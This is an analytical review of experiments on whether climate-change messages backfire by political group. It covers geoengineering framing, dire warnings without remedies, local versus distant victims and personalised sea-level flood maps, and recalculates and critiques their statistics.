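The largest experiment to vary the remedy came from researchers who think beliefs can serve as badges of group identity. For *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) recruited 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset climate change, for example by pulling carbon dioxide out of the air or making clouds more reflective. The researchers think science communication has two channels, one for information and one for its cultural meaning, or what accepting the information would imply about a person's values and loyalties.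 They wanted to change the cultural meaning while keeping the information the same.

The working paper *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reports that participants first read one of three newspaper stories. In one, an invented academy of geophysical scientists called for stricter limits on carbon emissions. In another, it called for more investment in geoengineering. The third, a control, was about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights.

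Everyone then read the same scientific article, which the researchers had assembled from two real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so planned limits would not prevent flooded coasts and droughts like the American Dust Bowl. The danger would last more than a thousand years even if all emissions stopped at once. The article proposed no remedy, and the news stories made clear that the scientists who wrote it had no connection with the academy. Readers who thought the academy was pushing a political agenda therefore had little reason to trust this separate team less, which helps to rule out reasonable distrust as an explanation for doubts about the article.

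Participants answered four questions about the study, including how convincing it was and whether its authors were biased. Four more questions measured their concern about climate change. After removing people who finished in under six minutes, the researchers had 2,829 responses.

The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between a typical egalitarian communitarian and a typical hierarchical individualist. The figures are calculated from the regression coefficients in the working paper, where "typical" is taken to mean one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales.

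| Measure | Traffic lights | Emission limits | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the study, United States | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rating of the study, England | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rating of the study, both countries | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Concern about climate change, both countries | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

In both countries, people disagreed less about the study after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. But the gap with geoengineering was not reliably smaller than the gap with traffic lights. Reading about emission limits therefore seems to have widened the usual divide, most clearly in the United States, while reading about geoengineering seems not to have.

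The gap narrowed because both groups changed their ratings. Compared with the emission-limits version, hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 standard deviations higher in the geoengineering version, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The researchers were content with this because they wanted people with different values to consider evidence in the same way. It would not have helped a campaigner who wanted more people to accept the evidence, since acceptance fell in one group about as much as it rose in the other.

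Both theories can explain that pattern. Kahan and his colleagues would say that a story about human ingenuity overcoming natural limits flatters individualists as a group, but not egalitarians. Campbell and Kay would say that many egalitarians dislike spraying clouds from ships and doubted the study for that reason. Democrats in the 2014 experiment showed no such reaction to green technology, presumably because few of them object to it.

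The stories differed in their pictures as well as their remedies. The story calling for emission limits showed smokestacks and a group of Indian women beneath a banner about saving the climate. The geoengineering story showed artists' impressions of machines, including carbon scrubbers in a mountain wilderness. The researchers chose these images to strengthen each story's cultural meaning. That suited their purpose, but it means we can't tell how much of the effect came from the policy and how much from the pictures.

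Andy Skuce raised a different objection to the experiment in Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, where he argued that the geoengineering story misrepresented scientific opinion. The published abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to restrictions on emissions, but the invented academy presented it as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. If Skuce is right, an accurate story would have had to mention emission limits alongside geoengineering, so individualists would still have encountered the remedy they dislike. This is a serious problem for using the result in practice, but less serious for the theory, which only requires participants to believe what they read.

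People who read the geoengineering story were slightly more concerned about the climate than those who read about traffic lights, by 0.13 standard deviations. Some commentators had feared that talk of a technical fix would make people complacent.

### Warnings that offer no way out

Some warnings mention no remedy, or suggest that none will work. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed that dire messages about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. People can protect that belief by denying the warming. This reaction differs from solution aversion and identity protection because it doesn't depend on an opinion about regulation or a wish to please a group.

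Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes two experiments. In one, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world, then answered questions about climate change. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest on sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Across the research, dire messages made people with a strong belief in a just world less sceptical if the messages included solutions and more sceptical if they did not. People with a weak belief did not show this pattern.

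The finding became popular with people who advise campaigners, but it rests on only 45 participants. With about 22 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 0.8 standard deviations, and few messages have effects close to that large. Small experiments that reach statistical significance also tend to overstate the effect, because only a large estimate, usually inflated by chance, can be significant in a small sample.

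Willer and Feinberg evidently had doubts too. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and two colleagues proposed direct and conceptual replications because they judged the original studies underpowered and public opinion had since shifted. The replications would involve 6,860 people in all, roughly 150 times as many as the sentence experiment. The proposal contains no results. Until such results support it, the 2011 finding is best treated as an interesting guess, which isn't a strong enough reason for a campaigner to drop an alarming fact.

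If the guess is right, it bears on nearness, because a nearer danger leaves less time to deal with it. A reader who learns that AI may replace nurses by 2060 can imagine decades of retraining and new laws, but with a date of 2026 the same problem may seem unsolvable. An experiment that changed only the date could therefore also make the danger seem less solvable, even if the researchers didn't intend it. None of the experiments in this section varied how near the danger was, so it remains a prediction that nearness makes a disliked remedy more threatening or the lack of a remedy more frightening.

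### Changed beliefs or changed answers

A survey records what people are willing to say, which may differ from what they believe. A Republican who privately expects about 3 degrees of warming might read about a carbon tax, see where the questions are heading, and answer 1 degree because he doesn't want the survey to help anyone pass the tax. His belief hasn't changed, but in the data he looks the same as someone whose dislike of the tax has persuaded him that the planet will barely warm.

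Campbell and Kay's design gives some protection against this, since participants also evaluated the policy and could express their dislike there. It doesn't rule it out, because people like to look consistent, and it is uncomfortable to reject the only remedy offered while agreeing that the problem is grave. They can avoid that discomfort by giving a lower estimate of the warming, whether or not they believe it.

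The geoengineering experiment suggests that deeper beliefs may be hard to move. The remedy changed how people with different worldviews rated one unfamiliar study, but the gap in their concern about climate change stayed almost the same. Two explanations fit the data. Participants may have used the rating to express approval or disapproval of the story they had just read. Kahan and colleagues more charitably suggest that people already had firm opinions about the climate, which one article was unlikely to shift. The researchers expect any real convergence to take repeated exposure over time.

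Experimenters could get better evidence by paying participants for accurate forecasts about the next year, so that a false answer would lose them money. They could also question participants again a month later, with no remedy in sight, to see whether the doubt had lasted. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo show that such methods are practical. Their preregistered experiment with 2,284 Americans used real money and measured actual behaviour to test whether information about reflecting sunlight away from the earth makes people do less about climate change. Nobody appears to have applied the same method to Campbell and Kay's question.

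If Frank is typical, solution aversion is fairly easy to remedy by letting people object to the carbon tax before asking them about the temperature. If he has really persuaded himself to expect 1 degree, he'll need a climate policy he can accept, and even that may not be enough. Chris Mooney of the Washington Post, quoted in Physics Today, thought the 2014 study valuable but warned against assuming that praising clean energy as a free-market solution would depolarize the climate issue. A sceptic who has heard about carbon taxes for twenty years is unlikely to forget them because one article mentions green technology.

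## Climate victims at home and abroad

A campaigner who wants a danger to seem close can describe victims who live near the audience. Hart and Nisbet tested this choice with news stories about farmers, and the clear backfire among Republicans came from stories about farmers far away. Other researchers often cite the study as evidence that climate messages backfire on Republicans, but it gives campaigners little reason to avoid local victims.

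### Farmers at risk of West Nile virus

Hart and Nisbet recruited 240 adults at a mall in rural upstate New York. A third read no story. The rest read an invented news story about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus to people who work outdoors. The story included the names and photographs of eight farmers at risk. Half of these readers were told the farmers lived in upstate New York, and the other half were told they lived in Georgia or France. The headline, text and names changed with the location, but the photographs stayed the same. The story mentioned no party or politician.

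Everyone then rated three statements, for a total score between 3 and 21. Two called for immediate increases in regulation and taxes on industries that emit a lot of greenhouse gas. The third, which was scored in reverse, said that concern about climate change is unwarranted and no action is needed. Many Republicans dislike the remedies in the first two statements, so a reader could become more worried about West Nile virus and still reject both. The experiment can show backfire on support for policy, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone became less worried.

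On average, neither story changed support, and effects appeared only when Hart and Nisbet took party into account. The table converts their regression coefficients into approximate points on the 3-to-21 scale. It compares a Democrat and a Republican who are each one standard deviation from the sample's average on a seven-step party scale. Because the sample leaned Democratic, this Republican falls between someone who leans Republican and an ordinary Republican.

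| Change compared with no story | Local farmers | Distant farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Republican | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Widening of the gap | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Describing distant farmers as the victims raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans by about the same amount, so the average didn't change. Describing local farmers as the victims raised support almost as much among Democrats and lowered it much less among Republicans.

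### What people miss about the local story

In their results, Hart and Nisbet write that reading a story significantly lowered Republican support, without separating the local and distant versions. In their discussion, they say that Republicans who read about local farmers were "unmoved" and that only the story about distant farmers reduced support. The second description fits the coefficients better, although "unmoved" is a little strong. With about 80 people in each condition, the 95% interval for the local story's change of −0.4 runs from roughly −2.0 to +1.2, so the story could have lowered Republican support noticeably or raised it.

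They also give two significance levels for the interaction between the local story and party. They call it marginally significant in the text (p ≤ .10) but mark it as significant in the table (p < .05). Given the size of the groups and the spread of the answers, the p-value should be close to .10, so the text is probably right. The evidence that local victims polarized the audience is therefore suggestive at best. The evidence that distant victims did so is stronger, with p ≤ .01 in both the text and the table.

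The table makes the difference between the two stories look more conclusive than it is. Among Republicans, the local story did about 1.3 points better than the distant one, but the interval for that difference is roughly −0.3 to 2.9. The study is also small, so its estimates could easily be too large, and Hart and Nisbet warn against generalising from a single experiment.

They advised communicators to concentrate on local effects, and to include local implications in any story about people far away. They thought news coverage of climate victims abroad would probably deepen the divide between the parties. Citing the study as a reason to present climate change as a distant problem reverses its recommendation.

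### From party to fellow feeling

In Hart and Nisbet's explanation, party affects how much readers identify with the farmers, and that identification affects how much they support climate policy. A Republican who dislikes climate policy has a reason to look for signs that the problem is somebody else's, and can find one more easily when the farm is in France than when it is in the next county.

To test whether the story's location affected policy support through identification with the farmers, they compared only the two story groups, since people who had read nothing had no farmers to identify with. Readers rated four statements, such as "The people in the story have problems like my own", for a total between 4 and 28. Strong Republicans identified with the distant farmers about 5.5 points less than with the local ones. Each additional point of identification was associated with about 0.11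 points more policy support, so weaker identification accounts for a drop of roughly 0.6 points on the 3-to-21 policy support scale. The effect is small, but its interval excludes zero.

The coefficients also suggest a somewhat different account from the paper's. Hart and Nisbet say that the distant story widened the gap between the parties in how much they identified with the victims. But if their table uses the same coding as their diagram, with 0 for local and 1 for distant, Republicans identified with the local farmers considerably more than Democrats did, and with the distant farmers about as much as Democrats did. Rural Republicans may have more in common with a local farmer. On this reading, Republicans' sympathy for the local farmers partly offset their dislike of the policies, and the distant story had no such effect.

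In either case, identifying with the victims may not be what leads people to support the policy. Hart and Nisbet randomly assigned the stories, but they couldn't control how strongly each reader identified with the victims. Someone who already wants to tax polluters may say they feel connected to the farmers because the farmers help their argument. Policy support would then cause identification, and the correlation would look the same.

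Hart and Nisbet also combined the readers of the Georgia and France versions into one group. Farmers in Georgia are far away but are fellow Americans, while farmers in France are both far away and foreign. If most of the backfire came from readers of the France version, the farmers' nationality was probably the cause. If it came equally from readers of both versions, physical distance could be enough to cause it.

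### Tick disease and coffee

Haoran Chu and Janet Yang, who study risk communication, ran two larger experiments on the same question. In the first, *Taking climate change here and now* (2018), 1,086 adults saw an example of the effects of climate change that was either nearby and familiar or distant and unfamiliar. Liberals and conservatives differed less in how they perceived climate change when the example was near. But in both versions, participants' cultural worldviews and environmental values still influenced their policy support and willingness to act. Since the near example was also the familiar one, we can't tell whether location or familiarity made the difference.

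In *Their Economy and Our Health*, Chu and Yang (2020) varied location and topic independently. They recruited 950 Americans from Amazon's online labour market and showed each a cartoon, just under a minute long, about either babesiosis, a dangerous tick-borne disease, or damage to the coffee industry. Each topic had one version set in the United States and one set in Indonesia. They analysed the answers of the 854 people who could remember what their cartoon was about.

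The victims' location had no overall effect on how risky people thought climate change was or on their support for five climate policies. But the gap in policy support between liberals and conservatives was wider after the video about disease in Indonesia than after the one about disease in the United States. The interaction was 0.16, which means that each step toward the liberal end of a seven-step scale added 0.16 points more to policy support after the Indonesia video. The gap between a fairly conservative person, at step 2, and a fairly liberal one, at step 6, was therefore about 0.6 points wider after that video.

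Working from their coefficients gives the following estimates of policy support on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Video | Conservative | Liberal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick disease, United States | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Tick disease, Indonesia | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Coffee, United States | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Coffee, Indonesia | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

Liberals gave nearly the same answers whichever video they saw, possibly because they were already close to the top of the scale. Almost all of the difference came from conservatives, who were most supportive after the video about American patients and least supportive after the one about Indonesian patients.

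The coffee videos showed no such pattern. If anything, the gap was slightly smaller with the distant version. One possible reason is that a failed coffee harvest in Indonesia could raise prices for Americans, whereas an infected tick there would pose no risk to them. If viewers thought this way, they would have seen even the distant coffee story as something that could affect them.

Chu and Yang make two claims that these results don't support. They say that distant health stories "may backfire" among people who are dismissive of climate change, but everyone in the experiment watched a video, so the experiment can't show whether any of the videos backfired. They also suggest that communicators appeal to conservatives by describing damage to the American economy. In their own data, conservatives supported climate policy less after the American coffee video than after the American disease video,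 and saw about the same amount of risk after both.

The makeup of the sample is another reason for caution. Only 247 participants called themselves conservative, roughly 60 for each video, and more than half of the sample was liberal. Chu and Yang also tested several combinations of subject, location and personal values, and location reliably widened the ideological gap in only one of them. They acknowledge that several of their policies involved tighter regulation, which conservatives may have rejected for reasons unrelated to Indonesia. They recommend that later experiments include policies more attractive to conservatives.

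### Why distance might divide people

Chu and Yang explain their results with construal level theory. People think more abstractly about a distant country, which should leave more room for ideology, so liberals and conservatives should disagree more about climate victims in Indonesia than about those at home. This is the opposite of the prediction that nearness divides people by making an unwelcome remedy seem close.

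Some evidence on climate change fits the explanation. In the two experiments of *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, participants who thought of climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when judging its risks and deciding what to support. Those who thought of it as close relied more on fear. Scepticism differs widely between the parties, so a message that makes people rely on it less should narrow the gap. The result for fear is limited, because it appeared when participants reported their own fear but not when the experimenters induced it.

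A much larger test has since found little support for the theory itself. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) asked 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions to imagine something close or distant, then choose between abstract and concrete descriptions. They repeated one classic experiment on distance in time and one on distance in space. The effect of distance in time was 0.08 standard deviations, down from 0.92 in the original experiment, and the effect of distance in space was 0.04, down from 0.55. Social distance at first seemed to make people think more concretely, contrary to the theory, but that effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for some answers sounding more pleasant than others.

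Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract. Their result makes abstract thinking an unlikely cause of the gaps Chu and Yang found, but it doesn't show that the gaps aren't real. It also doesn't count against Hart and Nisbet's explanation that people care less about victims they don't identify with, because that explanation doesn't depend on abstraction.

### Separating place from people

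Moving a story from New York to France changes the distance, the victims' nationality and perhaps how bad the reader thinks the problem is. Wang, Tan and Tsai (2025), in *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences*, argue that changing several things at once helps to explain why experiments on nearness disagree. In an earlier study they mention, Minnesotans were more willing to donate after reading about climate victims in Kenya than after reading about human victims in Minnesota. The earlier researchers suspected that suffering Kenyans seemed more believable. If so, the local story brought the danger closer but also made it seem less likely, and the two changes worked against each other.

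One way to avoid this problem is to keep the victims the same and change only how far away they seem. *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (2018) gave Americans a visual task that made the Maldives, an island nation facing severe climate impacts, look relatively near or far. People who saw the nearer version judged the islands to be closer and described the impacts there in more concrete language, but they did not support climate policy any more than the others did. Making a place feel closer evidently isn't enough to raise support when the people who live there are still strangers.

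Wang and colleagues changed each kind of distance separately in a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge several invented cases whose features vary independently and at random. In February and March 2025, they showed 700 Republicans five floods each, collecting 3,500 sets of answers. Before the first flood, everyone read that greenhouse gases cause climate change and so raise the risk of flooding. The floods varied on five features, each with two possible values.

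| Feature | Near or severe version | Distant or mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The reader's own county | A county in a faraway state |
| Time | One year from now | One decade from now |
| Likelihood | Extremely likely | Slightly likely |
| Victims | Areas with many Republican voters | Areas with many Democratic voters |
| Severity | About 100 dead and 100 injured | A handful injured, no deaths |

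Floods in Republican areas raised pro-climate attitudes by 2 to 5 percentage points compared with floods in Democratic areas, or only about 0.1 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The flood's place, time and likelihood generally made no significant difference. The main exception was support for spending on flood defences, which rose when the flood was in the reader's own county. Severity had the largest effects, at 3 to 10 percentage points.

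The victims' party affected support for cutting emissions, support for flood defences and willingness to discuss climate policy online. It had only a marginal effect on how highly people ranked climate change among national issues, and no significant effect on their willingness to raise the subject face to face with other Republicans. Strong Republicans responded more than weak ones, as identity-protective cognition would predict.

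The result for time suggests that an earlier date alone neither persuades a doubtful group nor alienates it, which has some bearing on AI forecasts. But the flood dates were only nine years apart, while the AI forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment were 34 years apart. Floods are also familiar, so readers can picture the damage without being given a date.

Other research also finds that nearness alone does little. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 experiments with 57,855 participants and found a correlation of .03 between reducing the distance and climate action. The effect was larger when experimenters changed several kinds of distance together. As in Hart and Nisbet's experiment, an overall average can't show whether nearness polarizes. Some messages that present climate change as near may also fail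 to make it feel near. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* (Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages placing climate change closer in time or social group have inconsistent effects on how distant people feel it is.

### Which kind of nearness narrows the gap

Social nearness is the most likely explanation for why distance divided people. In each study where it did, the distant victims belonged to another country or community as well as another place, and when Wang and colleagues separated the two, group membership had the more consistent effect on Republicans. A study of disaster aid supports this. Charnysh, Kalow and colleagues (2026) showed 7,511 Americans an artist's picture of flood victims and varied the victims' race and nationality. People were less willing to support aid for victims in Brazil or South Africa than for victims in the United States, and the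 difference was largest among Republicans. Victims in the same country were not all treated as equally close, either. White Republicans were less generous to Black American victims than to white ones, while white Democrats tended to be more generous to Black victims.

Support for aid is an imperfect measure of concern, however, because a taxpayer may think Brazil's floods just as terrible as Louisiana's and still believe that the US government should help its own citizens first. Support for cutting emissions is a better measure, since emissions cuts help people everywhere, but it still depends on people's opinion of the remedy as well as their belief about the danger. None of these experiments shows that the victims' similarity to Republicans made Republicans more worried about climate change than they would have been without any message.

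The conjoint experiment can't show that the gap between the parties narrowed either, because it included no Democrats. If Democrats reacted just as strongly to victims on their own side, a story about Republican victims would bring the parties closer and one about Democratic victims would push them apart. Wang and colleagues suspect that group loyalty matters less to liberals, but they haven't tested this. The experiment also had no version that left the flood victims' politics unstated, so the 2 to 5 points could come from extra sympathy for fellow Republicans or from reduced sympathy for Democrats. If the effect is extra sympathy, it helps a campaigner to mention that the victims are Republicans. If it is reduced sympathy, it would be enough to avoid identifying victims as Democrats, as most news stories about floods already do.

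## Flood maps of people's own neighbourhoods

A flood map can show a danger in the reader's own street, which is closer than a story about farmers in the next county. Sea-level rise already divided the parties before the experiments in this section began. *Politics divide coastal residents' views of environment* (2014) describes a survey of coastal residents from Alaska to Florida. Democrats were 21 to 42 percentage points more likely than Republicans to see sea-level rise as a serious threat, the widest gap for any environmental problem in the survey. Flood maps were therefore a good way to test whether seeing one's own neighbourhood under water could override party allegiance.

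### The Florida experiment

In the last three months of 2018, the geographer Risa Palm and the political scientist Toby Bolsen surveyed about 1,000 people in 166 coastal ZIP codes in South Florida. They had noticed advertisements beside online listings of houses for sale that warned that flooding hurts home values and linked to flood maps from a nonprofit, the First Street Foundation. Half of the people surveyed saw one of these maps for their own area, and the rest saw no map. The map showed how far the water would reach if a Category 3 hurricane struck 15 years later, with the sea rising at its present rate.

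*Perspectives of Southwest Florida Homeowners and Real Estate Agents before Hurricane Ian* (Palm and Bolsen, 2023) reports results for 461 homeowners in the part of Florida that Hurricane Ian later hit, killing almost 150 people. Of these, 230 homeowners saw a map and 231 did not. Half of all the homeowners had lived in Florida for 22 years or more, and only 38% had flood insurance. In one question, they rated how far climate change is responsible for more extreme storms, from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal).

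| Group | No map | Map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (128 people) | 4.3 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| Republicans (191 people) | 2.8 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.5 | 1.9 | +0.4 |

The fall among Republicans was statistically significant (p = .01). Republicans who saw the map were also less likely to believe that climate change is happening (p = .05) and, though the evidence for this is weaker, that it is connected to rising seas (p = .09). The map did not affect whether people in any party thought their own home was susceptible to sea-level rise, or how much value they thought it would lose.

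The flood-map study is the clearest case of a warning about nearby danger backfiring along party lines. The evidence that the map widened the gap between the parties is weaker than the evidence that it lowered Republicans' answers. The p-value implies that the true fall among Republicans was probably between 0.1 and 0.9 points. If Democrats' answers varied about as much as Republicans' did, the 95% interval for the 0.4-point widening runs from about −0.2 to +1.0, so both parties' answers may have fallen by the same amount.

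Chance could also partly explain the results. Five questions and three party groups allow fifteen comparisons. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as p = .01 about one time in seven. The three Republican results are in the same direction, but people who doubt climate change tend to doubt all three statements, so the results aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

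Nobody in the experiment saw a flood map of a distant place, so although the maps of people's own neighbourhoods backfired, we can't tell whether their nearness was the reason. A map of flooding in Bangladesh might have annoyed Florida Republicans just as much, or more.

The map was meant to warn people about their own homes, but Republicans changed their minds about climate change, which it showed little about, and not about their homes. Identity-protective cognition can explain this. Opinions on climate change signal party membership, while an opinion on whether one's own home will flood is mostly a private matter. Republicans and Democrats barely differed on the risk to their own homes. Among these homeowners, 38% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought their home was susceptible to sea-level rise, and independents were the most worried, at 55%. But their answers about home values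 complicate this explanation, since 55% of Republicans and only 38% of Democrats expected their home to lose little or no value.

### How the Florida accounts fit together

In *‘Sea-level rise won’t affect my house’*, an article for the general public, Palm and Bolsen describe the whole sample, which also covered Miami, Fort Lauderdale and Key West. On average, people who saw the maps were less likely to believe that climate change is happening or that it makes storms more intense, and Republicans reacted most negatively. But the later article reports that the map had virtually no effect on these beliefs among the southwest Florida homeowners as a whole.

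Sample size alone may explain the difference. Republicans were 41% of the homeowners and Democrats 28%. If independents didn't change their answers, the average answer about storms fell by roughly a quarter of a point. A fall of that size would narrowly miss statistical significance with 461 people, but would normally reach it with 1,000. Another possible explanation is that people in Miami, or renters, reacted more strongly.

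A second inconsistency, which is harder to explain, is over whether the maps changed what people thought about the risk to their own homes. The results section of the 2023 article and the piece for the public both say they didn't. But the article's conclusion says that Republicans who saw a map were less likely to think their homes were at risk, and Palm said in an interview with Georgia State University that people who saw the maps were less concerned about their own homes. The results section is the better source because it reports the comparison itself.

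### Maps with the reader's house marked

The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and his colleagues Lubell and Hummel found a different kind of backfire in an experiment published in 2019. They surveyed 2,201 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and gave some of them a map of future flooding in their own ZIP code. People who saw the map became less concerned about sea-level rise, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the experiment, *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*. The drop was smaller where the map projected extreme flooding, but many people in places with some projected flooding also became less concerned. The map did not make people less willing to pay for protection against the sea.

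The researchers then tested more personal maps. *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, by Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues, summarises a 2024 study of people living near the projected flood line in the Bay Area, in Norfolk, Virginia, and in coastal counties of New Jersey and Florida. Half saw an aerial map of flooding by 2100 with their own address marked. Among people whose homes were just outside the flooded area, the map lowered the harm they expected to suffer personally by 0.50 points on a 4-point scale. Among those whose homes were inside it, the map lowered expected harm by 0.33 points (p = .03). The second estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.63, so it isn't good evidence that people inside the flood line reacted less than people outside it.

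The maps didn't significantly change how much harm people expected for their community, for more distant groups or for future generations. People inside the flood line became more supportive of flood insurance, but not of limiting development in flood zones.

In a separate test in California, Mildenberger and colleagues told people how flooded roads would lengthen their commute. They had modelled traffic using mobile phone data, and Coast Reporter's *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change?* reports that some neighbourhoods faced up to 20 extra minutes. Being told this raised the harm people expected by 0.23 points, both for themselves and for distant groups.

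### Did the fall differ by party?

Mildenberger and colleagues' summary of the 2024 study gives no results by party, so the best evidence on party differences comes from people's views on climate science. In the Bay Area experiment, concern fell mainly among people who accept climate science, who in the United States are disproportionately Democrats. A 2022 survey that Palm and Bolsen cite found that 97% of liberal Democrats believed climate change was happening, compared with 46% of conservative Republicans. The Bay Area map may therefore have narrowed the gap between the parties by making the more worried side less worried.

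The researchers chose the four areas in the later study partly to see whether the fall was peculiar to a progressive region. They expected residents of the New Jersey and Florida counties to be more sceptical of climate science, though both places had recently had serious floods. Mildenberger told Coast Reporter that the fall appeared in all four areas, whatever participants thought of climate science. That makes a large difference between Republicans and Democrats unlikely, but it doesn't test for one directly. A study with just over 1,000 participants, split by map and by side of the flood line, could easily miss a moderate difference.

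| Experiment | Flood on the map | What fell | Among whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2018 | Hurricane in 15 years | Belief in climate change and its effect on storms | Republicans |
| Bay Area, published 2019 | Future sea-level rise | Concern about sea-level rise | Mainly people who accept climate science |
| Four coasts, published 2024 | Sea-level rise by 2100 | Expected personal harm | People with varied views on climate science |

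The Florida map reduced Republicans' belief in climate change without changing people's sense of personal risk. The 2024 maps made people feel less at risk themselves, but did not change their view of the wider harm. These almost opposite results probably need different explanations, though writers often cite the three experiments together as proof that flood maps backfire.

### Reassurance without party loyalty

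Some people had good reason to feel better after seeing a map. A woman in Norfolk might live half a mile from the water and think there is an even chance that the sea will reach her house this century. If the map shows the house on dry land and she trusts it, she has learned something true and should worry less about her house.

Some people whose homes were inside the flood line might also have been relieved, because they had feared worse. A man who expected water in his living room within twenty years could be reassured by a map for 2100. But relief can't explain many people's reactions, because most residents in these studies already saw sea-level rise as a problem for someone else, so a map showing their own house under water was bad news. Researchers could test the relief explanation by asking people beforehand when they expect to be flooded. If it is right, those who had feared worse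 than the map shows should become calmer after seeing it, and the rest should become more worried.

The far-off date is another possible explanation. Mildenberger suggests that people struggle to grasp a threat described as a flooded basement 75 years from now. Yet the commute information was also about 2100, and it made people more worried, so distance in time can't be the whole explanation. Hardly anyone who answered the survey will be driving to work in 2100, so respondents presumably imagined their current traffic getting worse. The date may still matter for the maps, and an experiment could test this by showing the same flood with the years 2040 and 2100.

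Mildenberger and his colleagues think the maps draw attention to private property and away from roads, services and the local economy. Someone who vaguely expected the sea to disrupt life across the region now looks only at their own home. That would explain why the fall in the Bay Area was largest among people who accept climate science, since they had the most general worry to begin with. This explanation fits less well with the 2024 finding that expected harm to the community didn't change. A simpler possibility is that most people had already thought about water reaching their house, but few had thought about the roads. The commute information would then have given them a new worry, while the map could raise or lower one they already had.

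Another explanation is the map's colouring. Andrew Pershing of Climate Central, a research group that publishes flood maps, told Coast Reporter that pale blue shading can make the water look shallow. People may also believe the map but stay calm because they trust flood controls to protect them. Houston and colleagues surveyed residents near Newport Bay in California and found that those who trusted flood controls knew more about which areas were prone to flooding but felt less dread.

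Relief and a distant date don't explain much of the Florida result. Both should lower people's estimate of the danger to their own home, but that estimate didn't change. Nor do they explain why only Republicans became more doubtful about climate change. Palm and Bolsen suggest that Republicans dismissed the maps either because the maps challenged their party's position or because they didn't find them credible. But lack of credibility is a poor explanation for backfire, because a reader who thinks a map is worthless should ignore it and answer as if he had never seen it. To end up more sceptical, he would have to take the map as evidence against climate change, perhaps because he thinks its makers would exaggerate only if their case were weak, or answer out of irritation.

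The hurricane may have mattered too. Longtime Floridians have seen many storms, and a picture of storm flooding could remind a sceptic that hurricanes hit the state long before anyone discussed climate change. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by showing half the sample the same area flooded by an ordinary high tide.

### Money and unwelcome advice

Palm and Bolsen also suggest that homeowners of every party had a financial motive to deny that the sea would lower their property's value. A house is most families' largest asset. That motive could explain why the map didn't raise concern about house prices, but it doesn't explain why belief fell only among Republicans, since Democrats own houses too.

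The homeowners may simply have been right about the market. In late 2020, Palm and Bolsen surveyed 198 estate agents who worked in southwest Florida, and 84% said they had never or only rarely seen prices suffer in low-lying areas. Prices in Naples, on the same coast, rose by 27.9% in the year to August 2022. An owner who expected flooding therefore still had plenty of evidence that he could sell at a profit. The agents' forecasts for the next five to ten years didn't differ by party or by belief in climate change. That could be because making money from predictions encourages accuracy, or because all estate agents have the same reason to be optimistic. The survey also had a low response rate, with about 95,000 emails across South Florida bringing 680 replies.

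In the Georgia State University interview, Bolsen describes another experiment in which backfire was not confined to one party. He and Palm surveyed more than 1,900 people and suggested to some of them that they fly less, drive less and eat less beef. Those people became less willing to do these things and less likely to say that human activity was speeding up climate change. Bolsen thinks they may have disliked being told what to do, a reaction psychologists call reactance. People objected much less to proposals for new rules on businesses, which suggests that regulation is not always the remedy people resist most. The people shown the flood maps were not told to give anything up, so reactance is less likely to explain their response.

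Local warnings can work when the advice is useful and easy to follow. Nautilus' *How to really convince people to prepare for climate disasters* describes an experiment in which researchers emailed nearly 13,000 Australian homeowners in areas prone to wildfire. All the emails gave tips such as clearing gutters and cutting back trees, but only half named the recipient's suburb. According to Stockholm School of Economics' *When climate risk hits home, people listen*, naming the suburb increased engagement. Because everyone got an email, the experiment can't rule out backfire, but it shows that naming a place can make a warning more effective, at least when the danger could come this summer and the precautions take only an afternoon.

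### Living with a rising sea

Residents of a low-lying town may see water in the streets several times a year, which exposes them to the danger for longer than reading a map does. *Rising Seas, Rising Concerns* (Reny, Reeves and Christenson, 2026) studied this longer exposure by combining surveys of about 519,000 Americans with a measure of each county's vulnerability to sea-level rise. It found that people in vulnerable counties were more supportive of climate policy.

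Most of the detailed figures come from Reny and colleagues' 2022 working paper. After adjustment for party, ideology, income and other traits, people in the most exposed counties scored 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 policy scale than people in the least exposed ones, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. They were also 19 percentage points more likely to say that climate change would seriously threaten their own way of life. They were not reliably more worried about pollution or species extinction, so they weren't just more anxious about the environment in general.

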